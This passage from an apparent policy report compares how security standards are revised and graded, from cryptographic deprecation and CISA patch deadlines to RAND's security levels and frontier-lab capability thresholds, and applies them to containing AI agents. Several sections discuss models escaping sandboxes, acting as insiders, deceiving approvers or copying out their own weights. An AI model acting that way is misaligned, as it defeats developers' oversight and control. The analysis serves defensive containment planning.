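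The replacement methods may also need replacing. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Otto linked this research to the NSA's advisory, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice work. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers judged the results interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Anthropic nevertheless became somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the mathematics behind two of the standards. Security specialists therefore recommend "crypto-agility", which means keeping an inventory of where each method is used and being able to replace it without disrupting the surrounding system.

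AI can also find weak methods before anyone depends on them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a signature scheme that was still a candidate in a NIST selection process. Anthropic reports that the attack halves HAWK's effective key size, which for a 128-bit effective key would reduce the work from 2^128 operations to 2^64. The researchers also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, but neither result affected any system in use.

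### What carries over to AI containment

Much of the procedure could work for AI containment. A standards body could announce dates for deprecating and then disallowing a type of sandbox, which would give developers time to build its replacement. It could also define a legacy use, such as running older, weaker models in a sandbox no longer acceptable for new ones. SHA-1 shows the value of acting on a partial result, so if a model gets through one layer of a barrier in a test, the retirement process should start even if the other layers hold.

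Lenstra and Verheul also set a useful example of caution by deliberately underestimating the effort an attack would take and refusing to count on practical difficulties that attackers faced at the time. They also assumed that unpublished attacks were many years ahead of published ones. The December discoveries support a similar assumption about AI, since they came from models that the public could not use. A containment standard based only on the abilities of released models would underestimate the models that developers already have to contain.

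The arithmetic does not transfer to AI as well. Cryptographers can state the cost of a known attack as a number of operations, such as 2^69. AI capability has no such unit, and time horizons cannot serve as one, so a developer cannot calculate that a sandbox has, for example, 22 bits of margin left. Developers also cannot strengthen a sandbox as easily as cryptographers can lengthen a key. One more bit doubles an attacker's work with almost no effect on the user, whereas a stronger sandbox may slow the agent down or cut off tools it needs.

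Even if such a unit existed, AI containment would probably need faster revision. Under Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions, attacks use up 23 bits of margin in 30 years. If the cost of an attack instead fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye estimated for AI benchmark scores, attacks would use up about 3.7 bits a year and exhaust the same margin in just over six years. Nobody has shown that the cost of escaping a sandbox falls at this rate, but waiting decades between revisions would be hard to justify without evidence that the cost falls much more slowly.

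A standard based on counting operations also protects only against the attacks included in the count. In Lenstra and Verheul's experience, nearly all failures came from badly designed protocols or poor passwords, not from short keys. Sandboxes can similarly fail because someone left a wrong setting in place. In both fields, a new idea can also suddenly defeat a protection that looked sound, long before its scheduled retirement date.

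A schedule can't prevent the discovery of an unexpected weakness, but it can ensure that a replacement is ready. To prepare for quantum computers, NIST asked cryptographers for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. Those standards are now also the recommended answer to weaknesses that AI found first. If NIST had waited for those weaknesses before starting, the replacements would have arrived in about 2034 at the same pace.

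## How security ratings, control lists and patch deadlines are revised

Containment depends on a whole system, including the operating system, its settings and the people who run it, whereas a cryptographer can replace one algorithm without changing the rest of a computer. Governments have tried to keep standards for whole systems up to date by rating individual products, revising lists of requirements and setting deadlines for fixing known flaws.

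### Ratings under the Orange Book

In the late 1960s the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. An expert task force concluded that the technology of the time could not adequately protect classified data from users without clearance. The research that followed led to the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, called the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, which the Department of Defense published in August 1983 and revised in December 1985. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a history by a participant who reviewed the criteria before publication.

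Evaluators for an NSA centre examined commercial products and placed each in one of seven classes. The table takes its class names and counts from Lipner and its descriptions of the B and A classes from *The Orange Book*, an online summary. The counts include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | Name | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing; the class for unevaluated products | – |
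| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Audit records, and no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Sensitivity labels that the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | A trusted path between the user and the security software | 6 |
| B3 | Security domains | Access lists and protection against covert channels | 5 |
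| A1 | Verified design | A formal specification and strict control of changes | 4 |

In systems rated B1 or higher, a program could not copy secret data into a file that someone with a lower clearance could read. This addressed part of Lampson's problem by limiting what an untrusted program could do with data it was allowed to see.

The people who wrote the rating criteria expected vendors to reach C2 quickly and then build stronger systems, and the centre's staff called B1 "training wheels". Instead, 61 of the 76 evaluations ended at B1 or below. Commercial customers had little use for enforced labels, and in a Navy experiment, an email system built on the criteria's underlying security model was almost unusable. In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. More vendors then sought ratings, but C2 was well below the classes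 designed for computers shared by users with different clearances.

### Demands that grew without a revision

An early draft of the Orange Book named real systems as examples for each class, but the authors removed the examples before publication. The evaluators, most of whom had not written the book, then had to decide for themselves what phrases such as "named objects" covered. From 1985 they argued about this with vendors in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. An entry from 1988, which Lipner quotes to illustrate the evaluators' perspective, defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

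Documentation requirements grew in the same way. For the C2 and B1 ratings, the written criteria required only a limited account of a product's design. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on much more, saying they could not otherwise understand the products well enough to judge them. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the engineers. One vendor had to isolate the security software on a computer used only for administration, even though no untrusted user or program could reach that computer.

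Reinterpreting a standard is faster than revising it, which could help when attackers are improving. But in this case the new demands seem to have reflected the evaluators' idea of a proper product more than any change in attacks. Vendors couldn't predict what the next evaluation would require, and Lipner reports that they found the official process for settling interpretations opaque and one-sided.

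Slow evaluation also meant that a rating could be out of date when it arrived, because it covered only one version of a product. If an evaluation took two years and the vendor released a new version every year, the rated version would be two releases old by the time it was rated, and the version on sale would have no rating. Demand could also disappear during an evaluation. In 1990 Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor because too few customers wanted the product. A rating for AI sandboxes would go out of date even faster, since both the sandbox and the model inside it would change during the evaluation.

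### What the Common Criteria changed

The American scheme accepted only American vendors, so other governments created their own, and a company selling in both the United States and Europe needed two evaluations. In 1999 several countries signed the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. The main reason for this revision was the duplicated work rather than a new kind of attack. By the time Lipner wrote, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

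The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book's fixed classes with a catalogue from which governments and buyers could assemble requirements for a particular type of product. Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. This was a serious limitation once most computers were on networks.

For some years evaluators kept demanding extensive documents. Meanwhile, from the late 1990s, independent researchers found flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products held up no better than others. By 2005 some member countries doubted that the process worked. They eventually switched to narrow descriptions of security features, with tests to check each one. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough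 to justify its cost.

Evidence from real attacks therefore took about 15 years to change the method. The narrower tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they show only that the listed features work. An agent trying to escape a sandbox can look for a weakness in any part of it, including parts no test covers.

### Versions of FIPS 140

FIPS 140, the official test for cryptographic products, sets four security levels for modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds keys. Laboratories test each module, and a government programme reviews the results and issues a certificate. Version 1 of the standard dates from 1994, version 2 from 2001 and version 3 from 2019.

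NIST let versions 2 and 3 of FIPS 140 overlap so that vendors had time to adapt. It began accepting modules for testing under version 3 in September 2020 and stopped accepting them under version 2 a year later, as Encryption Consulting reports. It set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving all remaining version 2 certificates to a "historical" list. Vendors cannot use a historical certificate to support new federal purchases (Gervis, 2025, *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*), but agencies can keep products they already use, according to *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date*. Under this timetable, agencies could keep buying products tested against requirements from 2001 until those requirements were 25 years old.

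Predictable dates help buyers and vendors, but the requirements may fall far behind the attacks. Version 3 added tests at the higher levels for non-invasive attacks, in which someone learns a key without opening the device, for example by measuring how much power it uses. Researchers had published such attacks in the 1990s, about 20 years earlier.

Individual certificates also take a long time to issue. According to the tracking project sec-certs, the *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* spent at least 341 days in the government's queue, 250 of them before the review began. A Fortinet product, *FortiAP Access Points with FortiAP 7.4*, spent at least 348 days there. These are only two examples, but almost a year is a long wait for a certificate that lasts five years. Each certificate covers a specific version, so after an urgent repair users may also have to choose between the certified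 module and the repaired one.

### SP 800-53 and overlays for AI

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy requirements, called "controls", for federal systems. One control, for example, limits each user's access to what the job requires. NIST published the catalogue in 2005 and revised it three times by 2009. The fourth revision came almost four years later, in 2013, and the fifth more than seven years after that, in 2020. As the catalogue grew and more organisations built their procedures around it, a full revision took more work for everyone. NIST can also issue smaller releases, as it did in August 2025 to add controls on software updates.

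An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to one use without rewriting it. It selects the relevant controls, fills in details that the catalogue leaves open, and adds guidance for the technology involved. The SL5 Standard for protecting model weights is one example. Organisations that already follow SP 800-53 can adopt an overlay fairly easily because they have the staff and procedures to check most of its controls.

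In *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, Waters (2025) reported in August 2025 that NIST planned a set of overlays for AI. NIST proposed separate treatment for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that score or classify things and has little to do with containing agents. Work on matching the catalogue to NIST's guidance for AI developers was then still waiting for resources.

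NIST's control overlays project went from concept paper to partial outline in five months, which is quick for a standards body. But at the 4.7-month doubling time UK AISI estimated, the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete would have slightly more than doubled in that time. The project has since changed its name. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), an executive order of 29 September told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

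The choice of base catalogue may matter more than drafting speed. The catalogue's controls distinguish users, who have accounts and permissions, from malicious code, which defenders try to detect and remove. A hostile agent may fit both descriptions, because its developer gave it permissions and it writes new code as it works. Drafters can use an overlay to explain how to apply each existing control to such an agent, but they have to add any control that containment needs and the catalogue lacks.

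### Deadlines for fixing known flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) more directly sets deadlines through binding directives, which tell civilian federal agencies how quickly to fix flaws in their systems, usually by installing a software update (a patch). iTnews' *Tightened vulnerability remediation deadlines for US govt agencies* compares the first two sets of deadlines, and CISA's *BOD 22-01* and *BOD 26-04* (2026) set out the later approaches. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the range of deadlines in the newest directive.

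| Year | Flaws covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Critical flaws in internet-facing systems | 30 days from a weekly report |
| 2019 | Critical flaws in internet-facing systems | 15 days from detection |
| 2019 | High-severity flaws in the same systems | 30 days from detection |
| 2021 | Flaws that attackers are known to have used | Two weeks, or six months for flaws catalogued before 2021 |
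| 2026 | Flaws ranked by four risk factors | 3 to 60 days, or the next major upgrade |

The 2021 directive introduced a public catalogue of flaws that attackers had already used. CISA said it would add a flaw within 24 hours of learning that someone had exploited it, provided there was a clear fix. The catalogue can change every day, whereas replacing a directive takes years. AI developers could write containment rules in the same way, with a stable requirement to close known escape routes and a separate list of those routes that they update after each incident.

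AI was one reason CISA shortened patch deadlines in 2026, along with attackers' exploitation of known flaws more generally. In the directive, issued on 10 June, CISA warned that attackers' use of AI might shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. CISA officials also wrote that AI was greatly increasing how fast people discover flaws, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

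CISA did not shorten every deadline. Each deadline depends on four factors: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the flaw gives them total control. Tenable, a security company, says agencies have three days to fix a flaw that attackers have used and that gives total control. Agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

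Even a three-day deadline may be too long. CISA's 2021 guidance reported that attackers had used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and half within two days. At that pace, a patch on the third day would come after the first attacks on at least half of such flaws, though it would still protect systems that attackers had not yet reached. The deadline may also be difficult to meet. According to figures from the telecommunications company Verizon, quoted by CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time was 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep to a three-day deadline.

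Agencies must start following the new timelines on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, had planned to make similar rules compulsory in June 2027 but brought them forward to the same date. Providers that still don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. Providers must also assume that attackers can automate the use of any flaw, unless the provider has evidence otherwise. This default is well suited to a time when AI is improving, because providers don't have to wait for proof of a new attack capability before preparing for it.

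A patch deadline only helps once defenders know about a flaw. If an AI agent finds a zero-day in its sandbox, the time allowed for fixing it does not start until they notice it.

### The November 2026 outages

In October 2026, AI helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the flaws could let an intruder take over a web server without a password. Attackers were already exploiting some of them. On 27 October, *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that federal agencies had until that Thursday to install the patches.

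Some repairs caused new problems. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes a series of failures in mid-November. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down worldwide, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights for more than four hours, and a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase. An NSA network for classified communication also went offline, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked to the PHP repairs. He said some systems had not come back online as expected after patching.

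Security specialists told Reuters that rushed patching was probably a major factor in the wider series of tech outages (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

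The evidence linking individual outages to rushed patches is weaker. The government and the companies said they had no sign that the failures were connected or that an attack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, so that failure doesn't appear to have come from a patch rushed out in days. Clayton's statement is the clearest official link to hurried patching, but CISA's directives do not cover national security systems, so its deadlines probably did not force the NSA to hurry. The outages show that patching can do damage, but not that the new federal deadlines caused these failures.

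An organisation that first repairs the flaws attackers are known to have used can spend longer testing its other patches. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. Some of the remaining flaws may become urgent if attackers learn to use them.

Under its 2021 rules, CISA would remove a flaw from its catalogue if the vendor's patch caused a worse problem, and restore it once the vendor had corrected the patch. Agencies that could not patch in time got no waiver and had to take the affected system off the network. An AI developer that finds a hole in a sandbox could likewise stop running agents there until it has tested the repair, though this would delay training or evaluation.

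## Security levels matched to the strength of the attacker

Patch deadlines deal with individual flaws, but a developer also has to decide how strong its overall protection should be. A graded scale lets the developer raise protection in defined steps and prepare each step before a more capable model needs it.

### Biosafety levels as a model

Laboratories that handle infectious microbes have used a scale from biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) to BSL-4 since the 1980s. Each level adds work practices, containment equipment and building controls to those of the level below. According to Lab Manager, a trade publication, staff choose the level through a risk assessment, so they may handle the same microbe at different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration.

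The biosafety levels come from a manual that two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health, first issued in 1984. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* states in its foreword that the manual is advisory and that no single document could identify every combination of risk and safeguard.

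Anthropic (2023) said it modelled its AI Safety Levels "loosely" on biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models, as for more hazardous laboratory work. But biosafety levels can stay the same for longer. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) shows an 11-year gap between the manual's fifth edition in 2009 and its sixth in 2020. A known microbe does not become able to get through a laboratory's filters in that time, whereas AI systems and the people who use them keep finding new ways through computer defences.

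Biosafety levels are also based on the hazard inside the laboratory, but a developer that wants to stop theft has to consider who might try to get in and how much they could spend.

### How RAND built its scale

For its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. It compiled 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal a model's weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees, compromising suppliers and breaking in with weapons. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, if several experts said it had been used secretly, or if most experts who commented thought it new but likely.

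RAND had defined five classes of attacker by their "operational capacity" (OC) before compiling this list. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprinted the definitions, which the table summarises. The budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
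| OC1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Intelligence agencies and leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

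OC3 also includes insiders, such as disgruntled employees, who have less money and expertise than a criminal group but already have access. Attackers in the top two classes can use state resources, including legal cover and intercepted communications.

Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the 38 methods were infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND generally placed a countermeasure at the level matching the weakest class for which the method scored above 1. For example, if a method scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but 3 for OC4, the defence against it would first appear at level 4. RAND then adjusted the lists through further discussion with the experts.

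### From SL1 to SL5

Each of RAND's security levels includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The table gives a few typical additions.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Login with more than a password; fairly frequent software updates; basic staff training |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; compulsory outside security reviews |
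| SL3 | OC3 | Access to weights only through restricted software; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | OC4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection of weights even while a processor is using them; four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

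The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte would take almost four months, which gives defenders time to notice. Experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt that work.

The step from SL2 to SL3 is important because SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, developers have to assume that an attacker may have unexpected access or knowledge. At SL4, they can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so they have to build the essential protections into specialised hardware, which may mean redesigning data centres.

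RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe that standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Isolating stored weights would help, but a commercial model has to answer customers online, so RAND called for new hardware that could run a model while tightly restricting access to its weights. It also expected developers to need help from national security agencies. SL5 requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority operations.

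The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the highest levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that meets the SL4 list can therefore be less sure of getting the intended protection than one that meets the SL2 list.

Several groups have since worked towards SL5. Thiergart (May 2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people that aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that it later grew to more than 50 participants. The 2026 SL5 Standard starts with the requirements that take longest to build. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the level. The Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives 2028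 as the task force's target for protecting developers against states, which suggests that RAND's judgement still holds.

### How Google and Anthropic use the levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could cause severe harm through misuse. Such misuse covers large-scale manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Earlier versions recommended Security Level 2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI. The new level adds measures such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

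Google chose this level by weighing the risk of theft against the burden of preventing it. The people who would gain most from a model's help with biological or chemical weapons have few or moderate resources, so Google thinks they are unlikely to use OC3 skill to steal weights. It accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. That argument is weaker if attackers can use a stolen model before defenders have fixed the flaws it finds. Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of its AI research teams.

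Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, says its two most demanding thresholds would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". One threshold covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and the other covers models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following that recommendation unconditionally, without regard to what competitors do. In its own plan, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards for the weapons threshold. For automated research, it promises ambitious security projects and close monitoring of its internal AI development, but no particular RAND level.

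Security levels with similar numbers can also require different protection. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including, for example, a senior member of the research team. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard must stop. It argued that the weapons threat it had in mind depended on many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a way around the model's safeguards than through theft. This may be a sensible priority, but it means that ASL-3 promises less protection against insiders than SL3.

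### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

A competitor can also gain from stealing a developer's methods. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker. They drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts.

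Weights are large files that a developer can keep on a few guarded servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents, messages and several people's memories at once. It may also be simple enough to explain in a few sentences. Workshop participants said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of a terabyte for months, but it would not prevent that kind of leak.

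The six attack vectors added in the 2026 report include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and learning from former staff. The experts rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords and exploiting incorrect settings, which succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments by encryption. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and typical measures include travel restrictions and living quarters on site. These rules would make research much harder, because researchers often need to combine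 ideas from different areas.

The harm from a leaked insight, such as a training method, depends on who receives it. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but needs chips, data and skilled staff to benefit from a stolen training method. A thief who has these can apply the method to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore let organisations choose separate security levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Securing an insight still requires suitable protection for models built with it, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them.

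### When attackers have AI help

RAND's attacker classes combine skill, staff, time and money. These rose together when skill came only from people, but AI can provide some of the skill at a much lower price. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers who have fewer resources.

The budgets give a rough idea of how quickly the classes could become outdated. An OC3 operation can cost up to $1 million, 100 times the OC2 limit of $10,000. If the cost of the necessary skill fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye estimated for AI benchmarks, an OC2 budget would buy the same skill after about 22 months. If the cost fell fivefold a year, this would take just under three years. RAND warned that some of its 2024 feasibility scores might change substantially.

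This calculation applies only to work that AI can do. A cheaper model does not give a criminal an intelligence agency's legal cover, an employee willing to take bribes or the ability to intercept communications. AI may therefore produce attackers who don't fit any class, with a state's ability to find software flaws but an amateur's physical resources. RAND's scale assumes that each class has all the abilities of those below it, so rating such an attacker OC2 would understate their hacking ability, and rating them OC4 would overstate their physical resources.

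The scale can still adapt because RAND scored each attack method separately. SL4 requires four independent layers partly because states have access to many zero-days. If AI gave criminal groups similar access, RAND's procedure would support moving that requirement down to SL3 without also moving every defence against physical attack. But someone would have to repeat the scoring regularly, and developers would have to accept a more expensive SL3.

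The scores also estimate only the chance that a single operation succeeds. If AI lets the same criminals attack far more often, it may be worth defending against a method with a low score, even though each attempt is no more skilful than before.

### When the attacker is the model

RAND's 2024 scale covers the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It leaves out other harms that a model inside the developer's systems could cause, such as sabotaging research or attacking another company. A developer could therefore secure its weights to SL4 and still have a poorly contained agent.

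Google acknowledges part of this problem. In a footnote on its levels for automated research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), it says RAND did not design the scale for this case but calls it the most useful reference available. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the company's 2024 revision, Anthropic's original policy dealt with "containment", including a model copying out its own weights, but the revised policy dealt only with security.

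An agent most resembles an insider, since it starts with access that the developer granted. But the insiders in RAND's OC3 class have much less expertise than the criminal groups in that class. A frontier model could combine an employee's access with specialist hacking skill, and many copies of it could run at once. SL3 protections designed for insiders with limited skill may not be enough.

Some requirements work whether the attacker is a person or a model. A hardware limit slows any large transfer, and a rule that two people must approve access to weights also stops an agent acting alone, provided it cannot deceive both people or control their accounts. Background checks, guards and exit interviews offer little protection against a model. A developer using RAND's levels for containment would need to identify which measures still work against an agent, then add controls on harmful actions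 other than theft.

AI tools can also weaken protection without intent to escape. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access might reveal one team's secrets to an employee on another team. Their ISL4 measures include a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the organisation's own machines.

### Whether one label can describe uneven protection

RAND warns that extra spending on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. An average across categories would hide the most important gap. Suppose attackers have nine independent routes to a developer's model weights. Eight each have a 1% chance of being breached in a year, and the ninth, perhaps a forgotten copy on a less secure server, has a 30% chance. The chance of at least one theft is about 35%. Halving the risk on each of the eight lowers this only to about 33%, but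 reducing the ninth route's risk to 1% lowers it to about 9%.

Developers also have considerable freedom in deciding what a level means. Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, which RAND describes as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google can also accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same degree. Anthropic found lists of controls "overly rigid" and now defines future levels by the argument a developer should be able to make about particular attackers.

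That flexibility makes labels difficult to compare. Google's SL2+ addresses insiders and well-resourced criminals, whom RAND's SL3 should stop, but outsiders cannot tell from the plus sign which SL3 measures are in place. The GovAI commentary welcomes the stronger standard but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

A developer could give more useful information by stating a level for each of RAND's nine categories, with the date of the last test. It would also need to cover each setting where it uses the weights, since RAND distinguishes training, research, internal use, public access and installation at another organisation. Publishing all this would show thieves where to attack, so the developer might have to give the full profile only to an independent auditor or a regulator, and publish only the lowest level the auditor found.

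## Capability thresholds that require stronger protection

A developer with a scale of security levels still has to decide when a model needs the next level. The largest AI companies decide this with if-then commitments. If a model reaches a named level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company applies stated safeguards before going further.

The idea of an if-then rule, which requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a set capability threshold, dates from 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea, describes its first goal as getting developers to work urgently on protections. A company that cannot launch its next product without a safeguard has a commercial reason to build it. An if-then rule also lets a company put off decisions it cannot yet make. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels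 largely undefined, because it was harder to specify safeguards for models several generations away. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

### How an if-then commitment works

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in May 2025 set thresholds for dangerous abilities. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A higher threshold was the ability to substantially help state weapons programmes that already had experts.

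The policy also required Anthropic to assess a model fully if it was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of progress in getting better results out of finished models.

A full assessment had four parts. Staff identified the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause harm. They ran experiments to test whether it had the skills required, and checked that they had drawn out as much of its ability as a realistic attacker could. Finally, they forecast how much the results might improve before the next assessment.

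If Anthropic could not show that the model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. It would then apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model did not need ASL-4. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company could use simpler temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also would not train any model of equal or greater ability until ASL-3 security was in place.

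### Thresholds at three developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Google's thresholds cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. The main ones are called Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for some of these areas. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) describes the new levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

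The table compares the main requirements. The Anthropic row describes the 2025 policy because the company has since separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| Threshold | What it marks | During development | Before release or wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first CBRN threshold | Significant help to people with basic training | ASL-3 security for the weights | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse |
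| OpenAI, High | A significant increase in existing risks of severe harm | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse; for cyber, also safeguards against the model itself before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new kind of threat with no ready precedent | Safeguards against misuse and against the model itself | The same |
| Google, Critical (misuse) | Ability that could lead to severe harm | Adequate security for the weights | Safeguards and a safety case, for external release only |
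| Google, Critical (AI research) | Substantial acceleration or full automation of AI development | Adequate security for the weights | Safeguards and a safety case, for external release and high-risk internal use |
| Google, Tracked | Risk of significant but not severe harm | Adequate security for the weights | Proportionate safeguards; high-risk internal use counts only for misalignment |

Google and OpenAI both use the word "Critical" in their cyber thresholds, but for different levels of capability. Google's threshold covers a model that gives attackers enough help to cause additional severe harm. That is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical threshold, which covers only models that can attack well-defended systems largely on their own.

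The third column matters most for containment, because a developer has to contain a model long before selling it. Under its misuse thresholds, Google must secure the weights of a model that greatly assists cyberattacks while the model is still internal, but it does not have to show that its other safeguards are adequate until external release. OpenAI's requirements start earlier, and it warns that a model that can get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

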